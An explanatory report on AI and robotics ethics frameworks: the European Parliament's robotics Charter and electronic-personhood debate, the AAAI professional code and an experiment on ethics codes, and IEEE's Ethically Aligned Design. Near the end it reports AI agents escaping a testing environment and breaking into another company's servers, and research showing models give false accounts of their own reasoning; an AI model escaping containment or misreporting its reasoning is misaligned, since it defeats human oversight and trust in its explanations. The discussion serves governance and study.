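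The Parliament overstated the importance of reversibility when it called it "a necessary condition of controllability". A surgeon can control a robotic scalpel precisely even though nobody can undo a cut. The designers' licence goes further and forbids engineers to deploy a robot without safeguarding the "reversibility" of its operation. Read literally, that would rule out robots that perform surgery, cook or demolish buildings. A workable version would require designers to identify irreversible actions and add stronger checks before them.

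### The code for research ethics committees

A research ethics committee reviews studies with human participants before they begin, as hospitals already do with drug trials. The Charter's second code applies this practice to robotics. Under the code, reviewers should be independent of the research and competent to judge it. The committee should include men and women, at least one specialist in ethics, and people with technical, legal and lay perspectives. If a study concerns health, education or social services, the committee should also include some users of those services.

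After the committee approves a study, research organisations should monitor it in proportion to its risks. The committee should request a full account if a monitoring report worries it. If researchers are conducting the study unethically, the committee should consider withdrawing its approval, and the research should stop.

This gives the committee more practical power than the engineers' code gives anyone. Its weakness is its narrow scope, because a committee normally reviews research by its own institution's employees. A start-up without a committee would have to find one willing to review its work, and the code has no procedure for a robot that is already on sale.

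### The licence for designers

The third part of the Charter, the "licence for designers", is a list of 13 duties that a public body or a customer could adopt. The name is odd because no authority issues the licence or can take it away, and a company does not need one to sell a robot.

Some of the duties are concrete enough for an engineer to test, while others are only aims. The licence contains no tests, so the ones in this table are illustrations.

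| Duty of the designer | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| Build in obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches) | Ask people who have never seen the robot to find the switch and stop it |
| Make decision steps traceable, so that others can reconstruct them | Give an outside engineer the records of a trial and ask why the robot turned left |
| Develop tracing tools for experts, operators and users | Ask members of each group to explain the same incident with the tool meant for them |
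| Make robots identifiable as robots | Ask people afterwards whether they had dealt with a machine |
| Obtain an ethics committee's positive opinion before real-world tests | Compare the date of the opinion with the date of the first test |
| Analyse how predictable the robot and its users are together; evaluate benefits and risks with potential users | Check that the documents exist and that users took part, though this says little about the quality of the work |
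| Build in privacy by design | Only possible after someone specifies which data the robot may keep, and for how long |
| Ensure "maximal transparency" in programming and predictable behaviour | An aim, since the licence sets no level that counts as enough |
| Respect European values; follow ethical and legal principles; use trustworthy design; protect health and wellbeing | Aims, each of which someone would have to break down into many smaller requirements |

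Even the testable duties have gaps. Kill switches need only be "consistent with reasonable design objectives", and a manufacturer could argue that a switch on the outside of a security robot would defeat the robot's purpose. The duty to make robots identifiable as robots is better than it looks, because a designer can test directly whether people come to see a robot as a person. Nevejans worried that children and elderly or ill people might see an emotionally expressive robot this way.

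### The licence for users

The users' licence has eight points, which include both entitlements and prohibitions. Users may use a robot "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm" and may expect it to perform any task it was explicitly designed to do. In practice, only the manufacturer can fulfil these two promises, and no machine is free of risk.

Under the resolution, users should be aware of the limits of what robots can perceive and do. They should respect other people's frailty and privacy, for example by switching off video monitors during intimate procedures. They may not collect personal information without explicit consent, use a robot unethically or illegally, or modify one to work as a weapon. The weapons ban is clear, but it applies only to people who convert robots, not to companies that build armed ones. The resolution covers only civil uses.

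Nevejans supported the Charter's general direction but doubted its form, calling it a "confusion of texts in a single charter, devoid of legal force". The Charter combines a voluntary code, a committee's rules of procedure and a list of prohibitions, which call for different kinds of enforcement, and it provides none. The Parliament intended it to affect law only indirectly, by having the Commission take its principles into account when proposing laws on robotics.

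### A recorder, a register and an agency

Outside the Charter, the European Parliament proposed several institutions and devices to make robots easier to investigate. It proposed that advanced robots carry a "black box" that "records data on every transaction carried out by the machine", including the logic behind its decisions. It also wanted investigators to have access to source code, input data and construction details after an accident.

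Recording a robot's sensor readings, commands and movements is ordinary engineering, but recording the logic behind its decisions in a useful form is harder. In a program made of written rules, the recorder can store which rule applied. In a large neural network, a decision results from an enormous series of multiplications and additions, and a complete copy of them would explain nothing to an accident investigator. The Parliament nevertheless wanted it to "always" be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form that humans can understand.

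The recorder can also conflict with the code's privacy rules. If a home robot injures a visitor, its log is evidence. The log is also a detailed record of the household, and under the Charter the designer should delete a person's data on request. The resolution doesn't specify which requirement takes priority or how long the robot should keep its log.

The Parliament wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots and left the Commission to decide which categories needed registering. It suggested that a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence might run the register. The agency would employ regulators and consult outside technical and ethical experts. It would monitor uses of robots, identify good standards, recommend regulation and advise public authorities, but the resolution gives it no power to fine companies or ban products. Delvaux's draft had called for the agency to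 have "a proper budget" while also stating that the request as a whole had no financial implications, a contradiction that the final text corrected.

In a lesser-known proposal, the Parliament recommended independent bodies that could repair and update robotic prostheses and other advanced medical devices that people depend on, after the original supplier had stopped doing so. Manufacturers would have to deposit their designs and source code with these bodies, as publishers deposit books with a national library. This proposal is more concrete than most of the Charter, and it addresses a danger that patients can face even when the robot's judgement is sound.

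### Insurance and a compensation fund

The resolution dealt mainly with liability. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and that the defect had caused the damage. The Parliament feared that these rules would fail for robots that learn. For example, a delivery robot might leave the factory working properly, learn to cut across corners over months in a busy city, and then knock down a cyclist. The cyclist would struggle to prove a defect, and the owner could say that nobody had foreseen the behaviour.

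The Parliament considered two ways to close the gap and did not choose between them. Under strict liability, the cyclist would have to prove only that she was injured and that the robot's harmful functioning caused the injury, not that anyone had been careless. Under the risk management approach, liability would fall on the person who was best able to reduce the risk and deal with its consequences, such as the company that could have limited what the robot learned.

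To ensure that injured people could be compensated, the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for robots, similar to car insurance. Car insurance covers the actions of human drivers, but robot insurance should take account of everyone who might be responsible. A compensation fund would pay where no insurance existed. Parliament asked the Commission to study whether there should be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether contributors should pay once, when a robot goes on the market, or throughout its working life. Each robot would have a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors and any limit on liability for property damage.

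The resolution's main text presents insurance as "a possible solution" for the Commission to explore, but its annex states more firmly that an obligatory scheme "should be established".

### The dispute over electronic persons

Paragraph 59 lists six legal options for the Commission to study when it assesses the impact of a future law. Under the last, point (f), "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could in the long run have the status of electronic persons and be responsible for making good any damage they cause. The status might also apply where robots make decisions autonomously or deal with people independently. The Parliament did not grant robots any status or ask the Commission to propose one. In the debate, Delvaux said that robots are not humans and that there was no question of treating them as such, according to The Parliament Magazine.

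In law, a person is anything that can hold rights or duties. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Nevejans opposed giving robots this status. A company can act in law only because human beings act for it. If a human being also acts for the electronic person, she argued, the new status is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If nobody does, the law has turned a machine with no consciousness, feelings or will of its own into an independent legal actor, which she considered impossible for the foreseeable future.

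She added that insurance, perhaps with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively. She also feared where robot rights might lead, and asked whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot could demand a salary. The draft she was reading gave some basis for that fear, because it referred to rights and mentioned the possibility of paying robots for their services, with the money going into their compensation funds. The adopted text gives much less basis for it, since it mentions only a duty to pay for damage. Legal personality also doesn't include every human right, since a company can own a factory but cannot vote or marry.

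Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who had written the industry committee's opinion, raised a different objection. She argued that people would not become active and capable users of robots if the law shifted all responsibility onto robots or their manufacturers, and she criticized strict liability for the same reason.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics, including Nevejans, sent the Commission an open letter opposing the creation of electronic persons. They argued that people who thought damage by robots could not be traced had overestimated even the most advanced robots, partly because of science fiction. They also argued that no existing legal model fitted robots. Robots with the status of natural persons would acquire human rights, a company requires people behind it, and a trust, in which one party manages property for another's benefit, still needs a human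 being as the manager of last resort. The argument about capabilities has weakened the most, because AI systems now act far more independently than they did in 2018, but the legal arguments do not depend on it.

The best argument for electronic persons rests on the comparison with companies. Suppose a warehouse robot that learns on the job starts a fire and destroys stock worth €2 million. One firm built it, another programmed it, a third owned it and a fourth trained it, and each blames the others. If the robot were an electronic person, the owner of the stock would have one defendant to sue, with its name and assets in a public register, and the four firms could argue about their shares of the liability afterwards. Like a company, the robot would not need a mind to have this status. The status would also help with contracts. The Parliament noted that some machines can choose a business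 partner, negotiate terms and conclude a deal, and that it is unclear under traditional rules whose deal it is.

This argument is respectable, but it relies mostly on insurance, the fund and the register. All three appear in the other five options, and a legislature could create them without calling the robot a person. The difficulty of finding a defendant also has a simpler remedy. Nevejans considered a shop robot hired by a series of customers, any of whom might have taught it the harmful behaviour. She proposed a rule that the firm hiring out the robot stays liable unless the evidence points to someone else. A similar rule could attribute a machine's contracts to whoever put it to work.

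Making robots electronic persons would also create a risk that a default rule avoids. If the robot's fund held €500,000 and the law allowed no claims beyond it, the owner of the stock would lose €1.5 million, and the four firms would have less reason to prevent the next fire. The draft proposed such a cap for property damage, though not for injuries, and the adopted text still lists limited liability for contributors as an option. Defenders could answer that the law could require larger funds, raise contributions after accidents, or keep the firms liable as well. But the more safeguards they add, the less the electronic person contributes. The critics therefore have the stronger argument for any robot with an identifiable owner or operator. Electronic personhood would become more useful if robots began to act for long periods without one, though a legislature might then prefer to forbid such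 robots.

### The Commission's reply

Carlos Moedas, the Commissioner for research, gave a first response in the debate on 15 February 2017. He praised the report but pointed out that the EU already had laws that applied to robots, including those on machinery, product safety and data protection. The Commission was evaluating the product liability directive and consulting on liability for autonomous systems, and it wanted to gain experience from testing before designing a legal framework. In The Parliament Magazine's account of his speech, he did not address electronic persons.

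The Commission formally replied on 16 May, three months after the vote, in a document that the database Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310. According to The National Law Review, the Commission announced work on EU product liability and safety rules, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. It did not propose the directive on civil law rules on robotics that the Parliament had requested, but some of the Parliament's demands later became law through other legislation.

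## What does the AAAI's code ask of AI professionals, and do such codes change what they do?

The AAAI's 2019 Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct sets out 25 principles for people who work with AI and puts the public good above every other consideration. Nearly all of its wording comes from the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Researchers who showed the ACM's code to software developers found no measurable effect on the decisions the developers reported. The AAAI can do little to people who break its own code except at its conferences, where it can reject their papers and ban them for years.

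### The code's four parts

The first part of the AAAI's code contains seven general principles, which include avoiding harm, being honest and fair, and respecting privacy and confidentiality. The second has nine professional responsibilities, such as doing competent work and evaluating systems thoroughly. The third has seven principles for leaders, meaning anyone in a group who has influence or has teaching or management duties. A senior engineer without a management title therefore counts as a leader. The code's last two principles deal with compliance.

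The code is, in its own words, "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Some researchers at the AAAI's 2005 symposium were looking for such an algorithm, but under the code professionals weigh the principles themselves and should treat the public good as paramount. When the interests of several groups conflict, the needs of the less advantaged should get more attention and priority. For example, a team that could make a speech recogniser either slightly better for most users or much better for people with speech impairments would have a reason to choose the second.

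### What the AAAI changed

The ACM adopted its code in June 2018, seven months before the AAAI adapted it. The AAAI mostly replaced "computing professional" with "AI professional". A comparison with the booklet edition by ACM (2018) shows only a few substantive differences.

| Subject | ACM, 2018 | AAAI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People addressed | Computing professionals | AI professionals, and AAAI members in particular |
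| Use of personal information | Only for legitimate ends and without violating the rights of individuals and groups | Only in accordance with applicable laws and regulations |
| What people should be able to learn about their data | What data a system collects and how the organisation uses it | The same, plus where the data goes for processing |
| Response to a breach | Remedial action under a separate enforcement policy | Disciplinary measures such as suspension or expulsion, under the AAAI's bylaws |

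The AAAI's change to the ACM's sentence on the use of personal information weakens the privacy clause, which no longer forbids uses that are legal but violate people's rights. The AAAI kept the rest of the clause, including the rules on consent and deleting data.

The AAAI added no duty specific to AI when it adopted the ACM's code. Even the sentence calling for "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning was already there. The ACM had AI in mind when it revised the code, because many recent questions to its ethics committee concerned AI, machine learning and robotics, according to its magazine, Communications of the ACM. But it is still a general computing code, and it leaves gaps for a society of AI researchers. The AAAI's version has no rule on explaining automated decisions, on weapons, or on telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The European Parliament's licence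 for designers does cover the last of these.

The ACM's booklet also contains invented cases that show how to apply the code in four steps: consider who is affected, analyse which principles apply, review the possible actions and evaluate the decision. The AAAI publishes its code without such cases, although its members probably need them more because they have to apply general wording to a narrower field.

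### The clauses that bear on design

For example, four clauses of the AAAI's code affect how a team should design, test and run software that ranks emergency department patients by urgency.

Clause 1.2, on avoiding harm, defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". AI professionals should consider in advance how their decisions could affect everyone involved, and should follow accepted good practice unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. Those responsible for a system must undo or reduce any unintended harm as far as possible, and must make sure that any intentional harm is ethically justified. The ACM illustrates intentional harm with a security team that releases a program to destroy criminal services on a hosting company's network. The team may be justified, but it must still protect the company's honest customers.

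The same clause requires AI professionals to report any signs of risk that might result in harm. If an engineer finds that the software ranks patients who speak little English too low, she should tell her managers. If they do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. She should first examine the evidence carefully, because a mistaken report can do harm. The clause does not specify how serious the risk must be, how long she should wait for her managers to act, or whom she should tell after that.

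Under clause 2.5, developers should frequently reassess risks they cannot reliably predict, or not deploy the system. This is less strict than it sounds, because a team can always choose reassessment, and the clause doesn't specify how often to reassess or which findings should end the deployment. The hospital could specify both, for example by requiring a new assessment every month and after each software update, and by switching the ranking off if the software places more than 1 per cent of critically ill patients too low. These figures are invented, but an assessor would need figures like them to check compliance.

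Clause 2.9, on security, is the easiest of the four to check because an assessor can ask for records of each measure it covers: monitoring, fixing flaws after release, giving people a way to report vulnerabilities, and telling those affected by a data breach promptly and clearly. Under the clause, security features should also be easy to use. This matters in an emergency department, where staff who find a login too slow may share one password.

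The clause ends with a warning that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". This is softer than clause 2.5, under which developers should not deploy an unpredictable system without reassessing it. The softer wording is probably deliberate, because people will predictably misuse almost any general-purpose tool, including email, and a firm rule against systems with predictable misuse would forbid nearly all such tools.

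Clause 3.7 covers systems that become part of society's infrastructure. A fault in the ranking software harms one hospital's patients if only that hospital uses it, but if most hospitals in a country do, it can harm patients everywhere at once, and doctors may have lost practice in ranking patients themselves. A harmless product can therefore become risky without any change to its code, and a single test before release would miss this. Under the clause, leaders should monitor how widely society relies on the system, expect their responsibilities to change as it spreads, and set policies for fair access. Where no appropriate standards of care exist, AI professionals have a duty to make sure somebody develops them.

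### Enforcement

Every step of enforcement under clause 4.2 is optional, from a member's first report to expulsion, the heaviest penalty listed. The ACM has a more developed system, with a complaint form and a published procedure. Complaints should identify the provisions the member allegedly broke.

Neither clause 4.2 nor the AAAI's bylaw on expulsion requires the council to publish its decisions or name the people it disciplines, so the lack of a famous case would not prove that it has never expelled anyone for designing a harmful system. Secrecy protects people whom colleagues accuse unfairly, but it also means that other members can't learn from past decisions, for example, how often "frequent reassessment" has to happen.

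### Rules for papers at AAAI conferences

The AAAI has more power over researchers who want to publish at its conferences, whether or not they are members. For its February 2027 conference in Montréal, the AAAI requires all authors and reviewers to follow the code and a separate statement on publication ethics, and it may reject a paper if an author violates either.

The rules on publication mostly protect the integrity of research. Under AAAI's *Publication Ethics and Malpractice Statement* (2024), authors must submit original work, name the people who did it, disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and report errors they later discover. The statement does not address how a paper's methods might affect society. Reviewers must evaluate submissions "only for the intellectual content". A reviewer who thinks a sound paper describes a dangerous surveillance tool could report the concern to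 the organisers, but would struggle to justify a low score under this rule.

The conference's page limit discourages discussion of ethics too. Authors may include an ethical statement, but it counts towards the seven content pages, so discussing possible misuse leaves less room for results. Authors must also complete a checklist on how others can reproduce their results, but they submit that separately. The AAAI could easily exempt ethical statements from the page limit.

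The AAAI does not accept AI systems as authors on its papers, reasoning that authorship carries accountability and nobody can effectively hold an AI system accountable. People who use AI to prepare a paper must document its role and remain responsible for the entire text. Reviewers may use tools to improve the wording of a review but not to generate its content, and they may not upload a confidential paper to a system that might disclose it.

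A recent case shows the AAAI enforcing its rules. Before a conference, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. In an August 2026 letter to its community, AAAI (2026) reported evidence that some authors might be coordinating their bids to review each other's work. The AAAI is examining the reports through its ethics process and has meanwhile changed the software that assigns reviewers. In the main rounds of assignment, the software will no longer pair two authors who bid for each other's papers. It will also avoid other reciprocal pairs where it can, and the organisers will check the reviews from any that remain for suspicious scores. Penalties range from rejecting papers without review to banning people from AAAI conferences for several years.

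For an academic whose career depends on publishing, such a ban may hurt more than expulsion from the society. But the case concerns the fairness of peer review, which the AAAI runs and can observe far more closely than how a company tests a product.

AAAI approved a separate *Code of Conduct for Conferences and Events* (2019) on the same day as its professional code. The events code applies to everyone who attends, including sponsors. Under it, AAAI representatives can remove someone who harasses others and can call the police.

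### An experiment with 168 developers and students

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code influences the decisions of 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer, then considered 11 short dilemmas. For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

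The team adapted seven of the dilemmas from programmers' questions on an online forum and took four from an earlier study of business students. The topics included how much user data to collect, whether to report a problem, and whether to copy an employer's data onto a personal hard drive to work at home.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group, of 29 students and 49 professionals, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM's code. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The other group, of 34 students and 56 professionals, learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

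McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. The result for students stayed the same when the researchers excluded two students who had apparently not spent time on the code.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars detected official tests and cut their pollution only while the tests lasted. The published response counts imply the following numbers of people willing to build software that evades a test:

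| Group | Saw the code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

The small differences between the columns could easily be due to chance. The high figures for professionals are more worrying. More than four in ten of those who had just received a code that puts the public good first said they were willing to help deceive a regulator.

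None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story were willing to build the software, and students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that examples from the news may influence developers more than a code does. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomise which students knew the story. Students who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with, or may have recognised which answer looked bad.

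The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. On the dilemma about reporting a problem, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 59 per cent of those who didn't. The gap may well be due to chance, particularly as it was picked out afterwards from 11 dilemmas. But by a standard calculation, a study would need more than 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real effect that large.

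The design also made any effect of the code harder to detect. The comparison group had heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Some people in that group probably knew the ACM's code already. All participants reported what they would do in an imaginary job, where nobody could dismiss them for refusing an order or penalise them for breaking the code. The researchers did not test the effects of training, discussion with colleagues or enforcement.

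The result is still relevant to the AAAI, because the AAAI's code is so close to the ACM's. It suggests that sending members a code to read is unlikely to achieve much by itself. Research in other fields also supports this, though less consistently. Several of the earlier studies that McNamara and colleagues review found fewer unethical decisions where a code existed, while others found no effect. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, that found a code's mere existence had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

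### Why a code binds doctors more than developers

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and many had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics, which MedEthEx and the Parliament's Charter also draw on. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that these four principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI lacks.

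Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. Private AI developers work for companies whose main duties are to shareholders, and the people a system affects may not be its customers. If a bank buys software to assess loan applications, the bank is the developer's client, but the applicant is the one harmed by its errors.

Medicine also has a long record of what counts as good and bad practice. The American Medical Association's first code dates from 1847, and the profession has revised its rules after grave abuses, including the Nazi experiments on prisoners. Medicine's ethics committees, professional boards and precedents turn broad principles into decisions about particular cases. AI developers have few proven methods for doing this. Mittelstadt pointed out that people who all endorse "fairness" may hold incompatible views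 of what it requires, and discover this only when somebody has to build something. He found the ACM and IEEE codes short, theoretical and lacking in specific norms of behaviour.

His last point is that expulsion from the ACM or the IEEE, like expulsion from the AAAI, doesn't stop software engineers from working, because they usually need no licence. A doctor who loses a medical licence, by contrast, can't practise.

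Mittelstadt acknowledged that hospitals and drug companies face commercial pressure too, but argued that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. The AI Act has since imposed duties on some AI companies in Europe, so his picture of a largely unregulated industry is out of date there. Those duties fall mainly on companies, though, and do not give individual developers the kind of obligation to the people they affect that a doctor has to patients.

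His own history of medicine gives more reason for hope. Doctors had written codes long before research ethics took its modern form, so the AAAI's code may be an early step towards rules with more force. But doctors often learned their lessons only after people had suffered.

A code can also help when there is no penalty for breaking it. An engineer who refuses to disable a safety check can cite a published professional standard, which is easier to defend to a manager than a private opinion. The experiment by McNamara and colleagues did not test this use of a code, since their participants had no manager to resist.

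Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. Licensing would make expulsion a serious penalty, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument that nobody can usually trace a fault in an AI system to one member of a large team. If he is right, a licensing board would often not know whose licence to withdraw. His proposal to hold organisations responsible as well as individuals is more convincing, because a company can't escape blame by showing that 50 employees each contributed a little to the fault.

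### Reporting a risk against an employer's rules

Mittelstadt also warned that employees who put the public interest before their company's often face serious personal consequences. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how a duty to report risks can conflict with an employer's confidentiality rules, though the AAAI had no part in it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

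OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no further details of the violations.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

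The public accounts don't show who is right. An AI company has good reasons for confidentiality, since details of a security failure could help an attacker. But an outside evaluator can't assess an incident without information that the company would rather keep private.

The AAAI's code would give someone in this position only partial guidance. Under clause 1.2, AI professionals should report signs of risk. Under clause 1.7, they should protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, and even then they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". A system may be dangerous without breaking any law or rule, and the code doesn't define which authorities are appropriate or whether an evaluator invited by the employer is one. Under clause 2.3, a professional who decides to break a workplace rule for ethical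 reasons must accept responsibility. The code doesn't protect people who report risks, and the AAAI can't make an employer take anyone back.

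## What does the IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design propose?

*Ethically Aligned Design* sets out eight principles for the people who make and operate autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS), the IEEE's term for AI systems and robots. It also makes recommendations to companies, governments and courts, some of which have led to technical standards. But read literally, the principles on transparency and accountability require more than developers have shown they can achieve with large neural networks.

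### How volunteers wrote it

The IEEE launched the Global Initiative in April 2016 and opened it to anyone dedicated to ethics in the design of autonomous systems. The founders wanted to get past what the IEEE called "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding the technology. The initiative's volunteers met in The Hague that August but held most meetings by phone.

In December 2016 more than 100 volunteer experts released a first draft of Ethically Aligned Design for public comment and received over 200 pages of replies. A second draft followed a year later, with 13 sections instead of eight, and drew another 300 pages. The proposals were labelled "candidate recommendations" in both drafts and became "recommendations" in the First Edition of 2019. That edition is 294 pages long, according to Tech Monitor. Three chapters, including those on autonomous weapons and superintelligence,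 were not ready in time for it.

Ethically Aligned Design includes a notice that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily IEEE policy. But the governing board of the IEEE Standards Association passed a resolution that "endorses and offers" the First Edition to businesses, governments and the public for consideration, so a company can truthfully say that the board endorsed the document.

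### The eight principles

The second draft had five principles, which *Report Offers Guidelines for Ethics of Technology Design* (Calvo and Peters, 2017) listed as human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and minimising misuse. The First Edition added data agency, effectiveness and competence. The list below applies all eight to an invented company building a driverless shuttle bus for a small town.

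1. **Human rights.** The shuttle must respect internationally recognised human rights. The IEEE Global Initiative concedes that engineers may find it impossible to code rights directly, so it wants rights to be part of the company's ethical risk assessment. The designer would ask, for instance, whether a wheelchair user can board alone and who can watch the camera footage.
2. **Well-being.** The company should treat an increase in human well-being as a primary measure of success. A legal, safe and profitable shuttle could still fail, for example if it replaced a bus driver who was the only person some passengers talked to all day.
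3. **Data agency.** People should be able to see and securely share their data and keep control over their identity. The Initiative considers consent forms a failure, because most users click without reading them. It wants everyone to have a software agent that answers each request for data. The designer would let a passenger's agent release her location for the journey and refuse it for advertising.
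4. **Effectiveness.** The company must provide evidence that the shuttle works, for single vehicles and for the whole fleet, and state the margin of error. Suppose the shuttle detects every pedestrian in 3,000 independent trials. At 95 per cent confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 encounters a day, it might miss ten pedestrians daily.
5. **Transparency.** It must always be possible to discover why the shuttle acted as it did. The form depends on who is asking. The Initiative suggests a "why-did-you-do-that button" for users of domestic robots, details of the algorithms for certifiers, and a flight recorder for accident investigators.
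6. **Accountability.** The shuttle must have an unambiguous rationale for its decisions. The company should also register its intended use, training data and optimisation goals, among other things, so that anyone can find out who is legally responsible for it.
7. **Awareness of misuse.** The company must guard against "all potential misuses", which nobody can do, because nobody can list them all. The recommendation beneath this principle is more realistic: learn how people misuse such systems and reduce the opportunities. The designer might check whether a prankster could halt the shuttle with a false road marking.
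8. **Competence.** The company must specify what operators need to know, and the operators must make sure they know it. The designer could lock some functions for novices, and the town would write down when a supervisor should override the shuttle.

### The three pillars

The Initiative bases these principles on three "pillars". *Universal human values* means that A/IS should respect rights, increase well-being and serve everyone rather than one company or nation. *Political self-determination and data agency* means that people should control the data that represent them, so that the technology supports political freedom. *Technical dependability* means that systems should reliably do what their designers intended and be monitored to check that they also meet ethical objectives set in advance.

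A table in the First Edition links the principles to the pillars. Data agency, transparency and accountability belong to all three, human rights and well-being to two each, and effectiveness, awareness of misuse and competence to one each. Transparency is not limited to the technical pillar because the Initiative also wants governments to be open about how they make policy and law.

The pillars show why the principles matter, but engineers will find a second table more useful, as it links each principle to the chapters that discuss it. Most chapters pair "issues" with recommendations, and the Initiative suggests that readers go through the relevant ones as a simple impact assessment for their product.

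### Can a large neural network explain itself?

A large neural network calculates with billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than chosen individually by engineers. Emil Vlad, an engineer who commented on the 2017 draft, doubted that transparency would help much with such systems. In IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, he pointed out that a design can be completely open and still unintelligible, since people often use AI for problems too complex for them. He saw this as a trade-off between risk and benefit that the people affected should help decide.

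Whether the basis of a network's decision is "always discoverable" depends on what counts as a basis. A company that stores the weights, the input and any random numbers the system used can in principle repeat the calculation exactly, and in that sense every network is transparent. But, as with the Parliament's proposed black box, a copy of the calculation would not explain why the shuttle braked.

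The Initiative's chapter on law offers a more useful kind of explanation, called a counterfactual. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have agreed had she earned £45,000. Formally, if the system gives the decision *f*(*x*) for an input *x*, the explainer looks for a similar input *x*′ for which *f*(*x*′) is different. An assessor can do this with any network they can query, without inspecting its internals.

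However, it does not produce an unambiguous rationale. The applicant might also have got the loan on her present income if she had owed less. Both explanations would be true, and the bank could choose the one that suited it.

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, internal features representing Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento, as they had predicted. This is good evidence that they had found part of how the model reached its answer. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the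 prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the calculation.

Asking the model itself is easier but less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A "why-did-you-do-that button" connected to such a model could give a fluent but false answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found a similar problem in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen's team slipped hints into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

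On this evidence, developers can meet the transparency principle for some of a large network's decisions, with considerable effort, but not "always". Later methods may well explain more of them. They are less likely to make the explanations "unambiguous", because a decision that depends on several factors has several true explanations.

People often can't explain their own decisions either, as defenders of neural networks can point out, but a court can question a person and hold her responsible. The accountability principle makes more sense if it applies to the company, which can give a clear reason for using a network for a particular task and show what tests the network passed and what limits it works under. The register of training data and optimisation goals would support this reading.

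In its chapter on law, which covers A/IS in courts and policing, the Initiative itself retreats from the strict wording. It accepts that greater complexity can improve a system's performance while making it harder to explain, and it rejects universal transparency standards for legal uses. It compares transparency to knowing how a drug is manufactured. Clinical trials, rather than that knowledge, show that the drug works, and evidence that a system is effective and its operators are competent may likewise often be enough to justify trust. A table in the chapter sets 15 kinds of information against four groups who might want access to them, from operators to the general public. Every cell but one contains a question mark, for policymakers to replace case by case. This is a sensible way to frame the problem, but it doesn't give designers an answer they can use now.

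### Property, with some decisions reserved for people

In its executive summary, the IEEE Global Initiative calls it "clear" that autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS) should fall under property law. A robot would then have an owner, as a car does, and the law could attribute the damage it causes to the people who own, make or use it.

The chapter on law is more tentative. In its range of options, one extreme is to treat A/IS as property, which simplifies responsibility but ignores that A/IS, unlike other property, may make legally significant decisions on their own. The chapter suggests that governments also study the rules for livestock, children, and agents who act on another person's behalf. It leaves open whether A/IS could have some legal rights short of full personhood.

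The Initiative firmly opposes full legal personhood for A/IS for now. Its main argument, like one objection to the Parliament's electronic persons, is about incentives. If a burglar breaks a window with a hammer, the law does not blame the hammer's manufacturer, because the burglar's own decision came in between. If A/IS were legal persons, their makers might escape responsibility in the same way and take less care over safety. The Initiative also asks governments to check whether existing company law has a loophole that would give an A/IS legal autonomy. It would reconsider personhood if A/IS became conscious.

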